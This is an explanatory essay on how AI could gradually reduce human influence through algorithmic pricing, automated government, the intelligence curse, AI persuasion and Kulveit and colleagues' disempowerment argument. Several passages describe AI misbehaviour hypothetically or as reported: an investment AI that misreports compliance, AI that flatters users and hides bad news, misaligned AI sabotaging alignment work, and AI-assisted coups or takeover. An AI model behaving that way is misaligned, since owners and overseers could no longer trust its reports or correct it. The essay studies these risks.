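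Rents are a better-documented case of how this works over years. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each vacant flat. In 2022 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the software used private data from competing landlords. Former employees told ProPublica that clients accepted as many as 90% of the recommendations. A RealPage executive had said at an industry event that few managers would raise rents by 10% or more in a month if they set them by hand.

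In a hypothetical example, two buildings have 100 flats each. At a monthly rent of 1,500, both are full and each takes in 150,000 a month. If one manager raises her rent to 1,600, some tenants go to the other building, she lets only 85 flats, and her income falls to 136,000. But if both charge 1,600, each lets 96 flats and takes in 153,600. Neither manager would reach that rent alone. A program that advises both buildings and has the figures for each can find the higher rent and recommend it to both managers, who accept because earlier recommendations made money. As a result, 192 tenants pay an extra 100 a month and eight flats stand empty, though neither manager decided to keep flats empty.

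Tenants' usual remedy is to move, but this doesn't help if the next building uses the same software. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that renters in buildings that used such software paid an average of $70 a month more because of anticompetitive pricing. But the software can also lower rents. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings that used it raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times.

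In the real case, people chose the arrangement, even if nobody chose each rent, and a court could hold them accountable for it. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords knowingly shared data they would normally have hidden from competitors. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any private data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least a year old.

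Holding anyone to account would be harder if the programs learned to keep prices high without sharing data. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish each other for price cuts, although nobody had instructed them to and they couldn't communicate. Assad and colleagues found signs of similar behaviour at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had.

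A manager could in principle check what her software is doing, but checking takes time, and competitors who skip it can grow faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that it will often be rational for an individual company to use AI whose work nobody has verified. People would set the aims, machines would do the work, and a shrinking group of overstretched people would answer for the results. The paper calls this a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while people control very little of it. The prediction is theoretical, and the paper describes forces that could prevent this outcome, such as using AI to train new experts faster. Making companies pay for the harm their unchecked software causes would also give them more reason to check it. The rent case suggests that the law can do this, but slowly, since the proposed settlement came three years after ProPublica's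 report.

### Whether owners stay in control

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity wouldn't become powerless even if people lost most of their influence as workers, because people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and AI can invest the money for them at least as well as they could. The result would be extreme inequality among people.

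If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects these would fall to roughly the cost of the computing they run on, since developers could quickly make more copies. The systems would then have little left to save, and he notes that governments could tax any earnings above that. He also sees no reason why competition would push people to give property to AI, since an owner can let a system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

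Trammell's analysis supports the prediction about inequality. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth were equally productive, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The American figure could go above 0.75 because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, typically their own homes, which are of little use to an automated economy. Another reason is that only large investors can buy into many of the most promising private companies.

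In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that people would keep their capital for long. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowning aristocrats held most of the wealth and ran the government, yet within 200 years they had become a minor force. New wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. Nobody can easily buy a share of every new business in advance. Beren argues that even if existing owners captured 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth, their share of the total would shrink steadily. It would halve in about 69 rounds, or in about seven if they captured 90%.

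The parallel has a serious gap, because the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were people who could own property. For humanity's share of wealth to shrink in the same way, AI systems would have to keep what they earn, either because the law allows it or because their owners can't stop them. Beren assumes that AI agents are independent and build up their own capital. If people own the agents, wealth only moves from one person to another, as Davidson argues.

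Beren also argues that owning a company could stop giving anyone control over it. Shareholders already have little control, because managers know far more about any one company and care more about it. If managers thought faster than people and ran businesses that no investor understood, ownership could become a formality long before anyone lost their shares. A reply to Davidson's notes, from the side of Kulveit and colleagues, compares this to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a real say in what taxes his officials collected and how the money was spent. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides either.

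Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. This correction is fair, and it suggests that owners would notice and resist. But receiving an income is still different from directing what produces it.

Suppose a retired teacher owns shares that an AI system manages for her, and they bring in more than she can spend. She tells the system to sell any company that makes weapons, and it reports that it has done so. If it has, she controls her investments the way a taxi passenger controls her journey, without choosing each turn. But if the system has classed a maker of military drones as a logistics company, her instruction has had no effect. She still owns the shares and receives the same income, so she can't tell from her bank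 balance that anything is wrong.

Many people who own shares through a fund are already in a similar position. They rarely vote and couldn't understand the accounts. Auditors, analysts, journalists and courts protect them by finding out when managers cheat. Davidson would answer that in future an owner could ask a truthful AI to check. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they pursued their owners' goals. But he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of his critics replies that people may knowingly give up control, accepting great wealth now in exchange for letting AI run things later, and that competition would press others to do the same.

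Davidson is right that automation doesn't by itself move income from people to machines, so automation alone doesn't show that everyone will become powerless. But he wrongly treats income as influence. Owners keep their influence only if they can tell what a system has done with their money and make it do something else. Whether they can depends mostly on how trustworthy the systems are, and economic models can't settle that. People who own nothing lose influence on either view.

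Ownership also depends on somebody enforcing it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but an owner whose shares are seized in an economy that no longer needs her work has nothing else to live on. She can only hope that a court or a government will return the shares.

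## Government: when the state needs fewer people to decide and obey

Governments depend on people to make and carry out decisions. An owner who wants her seized shares back, for example, needs a judge to rule for her, an official to carry out the ruling and, if the other side resists, police to enforce it. Any of these people can refuse an order, make an exception or point out a mistake. Automation can reduce their influence by moving decisions from officials into software. It can also weaken a government's reasons to look after its citizens if the government no longer depends on their work, taxes and willingness to serve.

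### From officials to system designers

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that welfare workers and police officers, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, make much of public policy themselves because the rules never cover every case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies largely eliminated such jobs.

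The officials who once handled student grants knew many applicants personally, which didn't always help the applicants. The officials decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

Officials began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, and staff handle individual cases only when someone complains. The remaining staff mostly design, link and maintain the systems.

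Someone still has to interpret vague phrases in the law, but when software applies the law, a designer does this once for everyone. The designers of the student grant software interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. An official who misread those rules would have got only her own cases wrong, but the software applied the designers' reading to every student.

Exceptions also became harder to get. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could cut the fine if a road sign had been missing. Now a camera records the car, a computer sends a fixed fine, and the law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign. At first the notice didn't give the collection agency's phone number.

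Bovens and Zouridis see many benefits in this. Software isn't influenced by seeing who came by car, as an official might be, and research they cite found that decisions complied with the law much better when software supported them fully. Most errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and officials trusted it too much. *Digital discretion*, a review of the research, suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services while weakening professional and personal ones.

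To control the designers, Bovens and Zouridis want parliaments to examine how software translates the law, and agencies to publish their decision rules. They also recommend hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust. They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether it will also apply to teaching, nursing or policing.

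### Two benefits scandals

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, the tax office ordered tens of thousands of them to repay it, often tens of thousands of euros, and treated many as fraudsters. If a mother had received €8,000 in a year and should have paid €2,000 of the childcare bill herself, but could prove she had paid only €1,500, the tax office could demand the entire €8,000 back.

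From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International, officials weren't told why a score was high, so they had little to guide their checks beyond the fact that the application had been flagged.

But it was officials who read the law as requiring full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld their reading until October 2019. The law had no hardship clause. Not every case began with the model. In one of the best-known cases, fraud investigators stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families all used.

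In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated these families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on it. Members of parliament could have forced them to, but they weren't getting the information they needed. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, criticised a culture of withholding information from parliament, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs better political culture*. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) describes the failings as "serious and systemic" and involving all branches of government, but adds that the legal safeguards did work in the end. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

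Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Claimants declared their income every fortnight, but the tax records showed only their total earnings over a longer period, often a year. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If claimants lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above $150 a fortnight, she seems to owe $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 altogether, even though she owes nothing.

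Officials had used averages before, but had often also asked employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt, claimants had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that an average alone couldn't establish a debt, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times that such debts had no legal basis. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants never heard of his rulings. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the debts were wrong, but they carried on. The government gave up only when a claimant's case reached the Federal Court in late 2019.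 A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What people decided | To reclaim a full year's benefit over a small fault | To treat average income as actual income |
| What software added | It picked out applicants for checks, partly by nationality | It raised debts in bulk, without an officer checking the real figures |
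| Who objected inside the state | A legal adviser, 2017 | Lawyers, 2014; a tribunal member and a compliance officer, 2017 |
| When the practice ended | October 2019 | November 2019 |

Automation didn't cause the central error in either affair, since a clerk with a calculator could have averaged incomes just as unlawfully. But it made Robodebt far larger and removed the officers who might have phoned an employer. Without automation, hundreds of officials would have had to apply the averaging rule case by case, and some would surely have worked around it, as the Polish counsellors did with their profiles. Such workarounds offer some protection, but they aren't dependable, since Dutch officials enforced full repayment for years. In both Australia and the Netherlands, people who understood the mistake told their superiors, who had promised savings or toughness on fraud and had little reason to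 listen.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Both schemes gave wrong results, and a government could reply that it will buy better software. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that this wouldn't be enough. John Danaher is a philosopher, and by "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Officials may still supervise it or even sign the decisions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

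1. Legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's opportunities to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here means whatever gives a government the right to force its decisions on people. Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If only good results mattered, and some people knew best how to get them, those people should be in charge. Estlund objects that a government must justify its decisions in terms citizens can understand, and Danaher thinks the same applies when the expert is an algorithm.

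In support of the first premise, Danaher points out that few people judge a procedure by results alone. Most of us would reject a court that treated witnesses cruelly, even if it reached more accurate verdicts. He also argues that knowing the software's purpose is not enough. If it selects a taxpayer for an audit, she should be able to examine the factors behind the selection, though she needn't follow every calculation.

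The second premise rests on how these systems work in practice. Companies and agencies keep their code secret. Machine learning produces rules that even the programmers struggle to explain, and engineers build systems on top of other systems, so it's hard to understand any one of them by itself. Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. The staff know why this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the computer.

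Danaher doesn't want to ban such systems, because they may catch more tax evaders and could be less prejudiced than officials. He looks for ways to keep them and still let people participate, but finds problems with each. Human reviewers would have to rely on specialists to explain the software, which would bring back the rule by experts that Estlund describes. Citizens with their own AI assistants might simply defer to them. He notes that strong chess players could be at a disadvantage in human–computer teams because they second-guessed the computer too often.

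Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, starts from Danaher's argument and concludes that opaque software can be acceptable if it gives better results. He takes this to be Danaher's considered view too. He thinks it is a mistake to compare real software with ideal officials. He imagines a queen who judges trials and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A sage who never explains herself can make the queen's verdicts more accurate. Chomanski thinks the queen should take the advice, and perhaps defer to it. Real judges are opaque too. In one study he cites, judges deciding on bail said they weighed many factors but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

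This is a strong point against the view that human decisions are transparent. Still, a judge has to give reasons that an appeal court can examine, even if they aren't her real reasons. Chomanski also sees a problem of fairness, because learning how an algorithm works takes time and money, and people assessed by welfare software are usually short of both.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* gives a different reply, arguing that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads to violations of duties owed to the public. It adds that algorithms don't seem to be bound by such duties in the way human rulers are. Even if that is right, the officials who adopt the algorithms still have those duties.

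Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 was easy to understand. The scheme was still illegitimate, because it was unlawful and because claimants who showed this in their own cases couldn't make the department stop. People need to understand a decision mainly so that they can contest it, and understanding is of limited use if nobody has to answer their objections.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that to help people contest automated decisions, governments should have to justify the system as a whole, including how it spreads benefits and burdens, by standards set through politics. Under this proposal, Australian ministers would have had to defend averaging in public before anyone received a debt notice. A popular alternative is to tell applicants what they would have to change, such as having more money in the bank. Pamuk objects that applicants can act on this advice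 but not question it. If a mother learned from child-protection software that she could get her child back by moving house, she would probably move, whether or not the advice made sense. Publishing the model's technical details mostly helps specialists.

### AI in ministries and parliaments

Politicians have begun to use AI for their own work, not just for processing claims. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would be free of corruption. Rama remained legally responsible. If software really picks the winners, bidders have reason to bribe whoever writes the criteria or controls the data instead of the officials who used to choose. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders.

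Other governments use AI in less theatrical but probably more important ways. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asks chatbots for a second opinion. The United Arab Emirates announced plans to have AI help draft and revise its laws. The British government tested a tool that sorted more than 2,000 replies to a public consultation into themes, and reported results close to those of its officials. Such a tool could save a lot of tedious work, but it might also mean that no person reads a reply that makes an unusual point.

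ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. An official who edits a draft still has more influence than the benefits officer who can only approve. But drafting a rule forces a person to notice what it will do to airlines, truck drivers or passengers, and an editor in a hurry may miss this. These examples don't show how often politicians have changed their minds because of a chatbot, and public records wouldn't show it either.

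In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) predicts that governments will come to see human deliberation as a delay and cut it until nobody can do it well. The paper estimates that this will become irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards, but these figures come from its own simulation, so they aren't evidence about real governments. It still makes sense to reserve some important decisions for slow human debate, as the paper proposes, so that people remain able to deliberate.

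### Why rulers have needed their people

A government that decides everything by software might still serve its citizens well if it had good reasons to. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Educated and fairly free citizens made countries richer and their armies stronger. Duvenaud expects this reason to disappear once machines can produce goods and fight wars in people's place.

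A ruler who cares only about revenue funds schools only if they bring in more tax than they cost. If a year of schooling costs the state 100 and raises what a citizen produces by 400, a 30% tax brings in 120, so the ruler pays for schools. If machines do most of the work and the same schooling adds only 100 to output, the tax brings in 30, and the ruler closes the schools.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem "the intelligence curse" in their 2025 essays of that name. They compare AI to oil. Governments funded by oil can neglect their people because the money keeps coming, and Drago and Laine think that powerful people will likewise stop investing in others once AI does the work.

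Rulers have also needed people to carry out orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops didn't, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient machines would have removed that obstacle. Davidson and two colleagues focused on this risk in a 2025 paper on AI-assisted coups. It may be a greater danger than lost tax revenue, because it doesn't require the whole economy to be automated first.

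History only partly supports the claim that being needed protects people. Labour was scarce across Europe after the Black Death. Serfdom faded in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Being needed doesn't protect people unless they can also refuse, leave or fight back.

### Oil states and welfare states

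Political scientists disagree about whether oil is bad for democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross reported that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and found no sign that increasing reliance on natural resources made them more authoritarian.

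Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross argued in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profits. Anar Ahmadov's review of 29 studies that year found a small negative average link between oil and democracy, which varied by region.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and the comparison with AI is less direct because private companies own most advanced AI. A government that lived on taxes from five such companies would depend less on its citizens but heavily on the companies, whose interests it might put first.

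Norway is the standard exception. It already had a functioning parliament, free newspapers and honest officials when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed democratic. Drago and Laine accept this and want other democracies to strengthen their institutions before AI brings similar wealth.

Rich democracies also support many people whom they don't need as workers. OECD countries spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. Politicians are afraid to cut this spending because pensioners vote.

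Supporters of the intelligence curse argument can reply that workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw them later. That reply is weaker for people with severe lifelong disabilities, a small group that most voters don't expect to join. Rich democracies support them anyway, though often not generously, so moral beliefs and laws evidently have some influence. But both developed in societies where most adults worked, and we can't be sure they would last in one where hardly anyone did.

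Alaska, a small test case, pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends, but the legislature refused to pay them in full. Alaskans' power to punish a governor for the cut wasn't enough to restore the full dividend.

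Duvenaud expects worse where most people live on such payments. In his view, each group will gain by arguing that others deserve less, and unemployed citizens will have so much time to protest that governments will restrict their freedom. Wiblin notes the tension in claiming that people lose power because they have become such effective activists. Duvenaud answers that the state will no longer need people to move freely and get to work, so it will lose less by repressing them. That is plausible for a government that already ignores elections. In a working democracy, however, people living on state payments would be a majority of voters, so a party that proposed to silence them would first have to win their votes.

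### Who persuades the voters

Much then depends on whether votes reflect what people want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than stated agreement, because giving money costs people something. Even so, a large ratio can describe a modest effect. If canvassers persuaded one more person in 100 to give, an AI three times as effective would persuade three.

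An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, gives a better idea of the size of the effect on political opinions. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on average, and by about 16 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. Over a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

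These participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters won't do for a campaign. Suppose 2% of ten million voters have such a conversation and one in 20 of them switches sides. That is 10,000 votes, enough to decide only a close race. The effect could be larger if people ask chatbots for advice on their own. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots voter profiles from across the political spectrum. In more than half of the cases, the chatbots' first choice was one of the same two parties.

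The same power can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months.

### Tools for deliberation

AI may also help citizens agree on what they want. In a study published in 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one with the broadest support. Members criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided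 afterwards.

A preference of 56% to 44% is narrow, but software can mediate thousands of groups at once, while a human mediator can handle only a few. Someone other than the participants has to choose the rule that combines their rankings, and a different rule could give more weight to a minority that strongly objects.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on real questions in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the population, voted online on some 4,000 suggestions for the area's future, and AI tools helped to summarise the results. Participants agreed on far more than one would expect from national politics. They had chosen to take part, so they may not have been typical of residents, and local leaders were free to ignore the outcome.

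AI could help individuals deal with an agency just as much. Many people never contest a decision because they don't know how. A chatbot could have explained the averaging error to a Robodebt claimant in a minute and drafted her appeal. Danaher's worry that people would defer to their assistants is weaker here, because a claimant needs only one good argument and a payslip to prove it. But Carney accepted that argument in 2017, and the department kept sending debt notices for more than two years.

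## Whether people become obsolete, disempowered or neither

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia's benefits department, warned that Robodebt's demands were wrong. The department needed people like her to handle its cases, but it could still ignore her. Other people have influence even though nobody needs their work, so a forecast that machines will do all the work doesn't by itself mean that people will lose control.

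### Being needed and being in charge

People are obsolete at a task when nobody needs them to get it done, and they are disempowered when they lose influence over outcomes. A shareholder who lives on dividends may do no work that anyone needs, but she can still vote to replace a company's board. Conversely, an army can't fight without soldiers, but a conscript didn't choose the war and may go to prison if he leaves. Soldiers who refuse orders together can have great influence, as they did during the 1991 Moscow coup, but a single conscript has almost none.

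In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who researches how quickly AI will advance, described an "obsolescence regime" in which people who don't defer to AI can't compete. Companies whose managers insist on making their own decisions lose their customers, and generals who do the same lose battles. People in this regime are obsolete as decision-makers as well as workers, but they may still have influence. For example, a factory owner who lets an AI system run her whole business still has influence if it stops making weapons when she tells it to.

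The factory owner's influence may depend entirely on the system continuing to obey her. The philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement helps to describe such cases. Roughly, an AI system dominates people if it could overrule them at will, even if it never does. Incapacitated people can no longer act effectively on their own aims, and disenfranchised people have no say in their society's collective decisions. If the owner couldn't stop the system once it disobeyed, it would dominate her even while she was getting everything she asked for.

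Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than before, but the cultures themselves have become marginal within modern states.

| | Does anyone need them? | Do they have influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder living on dividends | No | Yes, while managers and courts respect her rights |
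| Conscript | Yes | Very little on his own |
| Owner in Cotra's obsolescence regime | Not to make decisions | Yes, if the AI follows her aims |
| People whom AI systems dominate | Possibly | Only for as long as the systems allow it |
| Incapacitated people | Probably not | Only through others who act for them |
| Disenfranchised people | Possibly | Not over collective decisions |
| People in relative disempowerment | Less and less | A shrinking share, though they live well |
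| People in absolute disempowerment | No | Too little to secure basic needs |

In 2026 AI has made most people neither obsolete nor powerless. Employers still need them, and AI has had no visible effect on total employment. But some people are already one or the other. A benefits officer who has to approve every case is needed for her signature but has no influence. If OpenAI's model has solved a mathematician's problem, she is no longer needed to prove that theorem, but she can still decide whether to spend a year understanding the proof. The claim that humanity as a whole will end up powerless is a forecast and needs an argument to support it.

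### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues argued for it in January 2025. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Position*, a paper that defends a view rather than reporting results.

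Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to function. They think the influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Societies visibly depend on people, but the idea that they treat people well for this reason is an inference. History supports it only in part, since slave owners needed their slaves and still mistreated them. Nobody can test it directly either, because no society has ever managed without people.

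Culture has depended on people too. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a religious community that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. Many harmful ideas have still lasted for centuries, so Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this dependence on people has limited the damage, and that the limit would weaken if AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers.

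The next claim is that AI will remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. If AI can also do the new work, people will have no other work to move to. This claim depends on AI that matches or beats people at nearly everything, including physical work. "Gradual" describes how society reaches that point, and slow improvement that stopped well short of human ability wouldn't remove the need for people.

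AI has started to replace people in some parts of culture, which can happen without anyone losing a job. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few of us have friends with limitless patience and affection, while a chatbot can supply both at any hour. AI systems also write songs and stories cheaply and tailor them to individual listeners. People still choose what they enjoy, but machines now produce more of the options.

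AI systems may pass cultural patterns to one another. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Fascinated users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the data that developers used to train later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could make a model from a different company, Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and although AI helped the pattern spread, it still depended on people choosing to share it.

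The argument continues that societies will drift away from what people want if those societies need people less. AI will also make acting on existing bad incentives more effective. For example, a video platform that earns money from addicted viewers could use AI to find what each viewer can't resist. Platforms already do a cruder version of this with tests and recommendation software. The extent of the drift is an inference from the earlier claims.

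Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to stop people from refusing to automate, because companies that keep close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Employers who hire people also have to pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules, while few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI. And once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer will train for it, so employers will find it harder to hire people even before the machines are ready.

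The same could happen between countries. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies. One keeps people in charge of most decisions and grows by 2% a year, while the other automates everything and grows by 5%. After 50 years the first country's economy is 2.7 times as large, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 19%. Its citizens may be content with that, unless the other country wants something they have.

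There is some direct evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But governments have sometimes overridden competitive pressure. They banned child labour even though factories that employed children had lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that regulation can help, but they expect companies to try harder to get around rules that cost them more. They also think that rules on AI would have to be international to last.

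Kulveit and colleagues argue that power passes between the economy, the state and culture whether or not the result is good for people, so a healthy democracy may not rein in a harmful economy, and public opinion may not rein in the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A well-meant remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would relieve poverty but leave people dependent on the state, just when the state has less need of them.

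Companies have often bought political influence. Whether losses of human influence feed on each other until none is left depends on how strong the links are. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in the economy, and each point lost leads to the loss of another half point elsewhere. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., or 20 points. If each point leads to the loss of another 0.9, the total is 100. If it leads to the loss of a full point or more, the losses never stop by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues show that the links exist but don't estimate their strength.

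The final claim is that people might never recover. In the past, states that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed, and rulers had to worry about revolts. Automated workers, police and soldiers would remove both limits. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could even die out, because people need a lot of land and energy to stay alive. This is the most speculative claim, since it depends on human-level AI, strong links between the systems, and a failure to act at every earlier stage.

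### All people or most people

Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if each AI system did what its user asked. Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He grants that ordinary citizens could lose their influence once governments and employers no longer need them, but he asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose theirs. These few dozen people would have money, formal authority and AI systems working for them. He expects power to become extremely concentrated, unless the AI systems are misaligned.

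Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, such concentration is ten times more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. This is a personal estimate, and others make very different ones. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result.

An obvious objection to Davidson is that leaders might see the danger and still be unable to stop, because a rival would gain from carrying on. He answers that there are few leading companies and countries, and that their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate. As a last resort, he suggests, the leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI systems compete, then come out and control whatever the systems have won. This works only if the systems still take orders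 after years of fierce competition without supervision, which he assumes they will.

Davidson thinks the hypothesis makes most sense if AI systems are slightly misaligned, so that they flatter their users and hide some bad news but don't plot against anyone. He doubts this would last long, because developers would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. Those systems would succeed if they were aligned well enough, while badly misaligned ones would sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger. But his argument leaves open the possibility that developers learn how to make AI truthful and then choose not to sell it that way.

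He also argues that people can wait, because slow problems leave time to understand them and better AI will help solve them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by the time the harm is obvious, people might have lost the means to correct course. This worry is serious where replacement destroys the skills or institutions people would need to do so, as when a bank no longer employs anyone who can assess a borrower. It is less serious where people can easily reverse a decision.

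Most people would lose their influence whether a small elite took all the power or everyone lost it, so for them the dispute is about who would have power over them. The difference matters more to anyone choosing a remedy. If a few people end up with all the power, the rest need courts, elections and competition law that can restrain them. If even those few are losing control, they have their own reasons to agree to a slowdown.

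### Truthful advisers

Davidson's case relies heavily on AI advisers. If engineers can make AI truthful, anyone can ask an adviser where the present course will lead and be warned in time.

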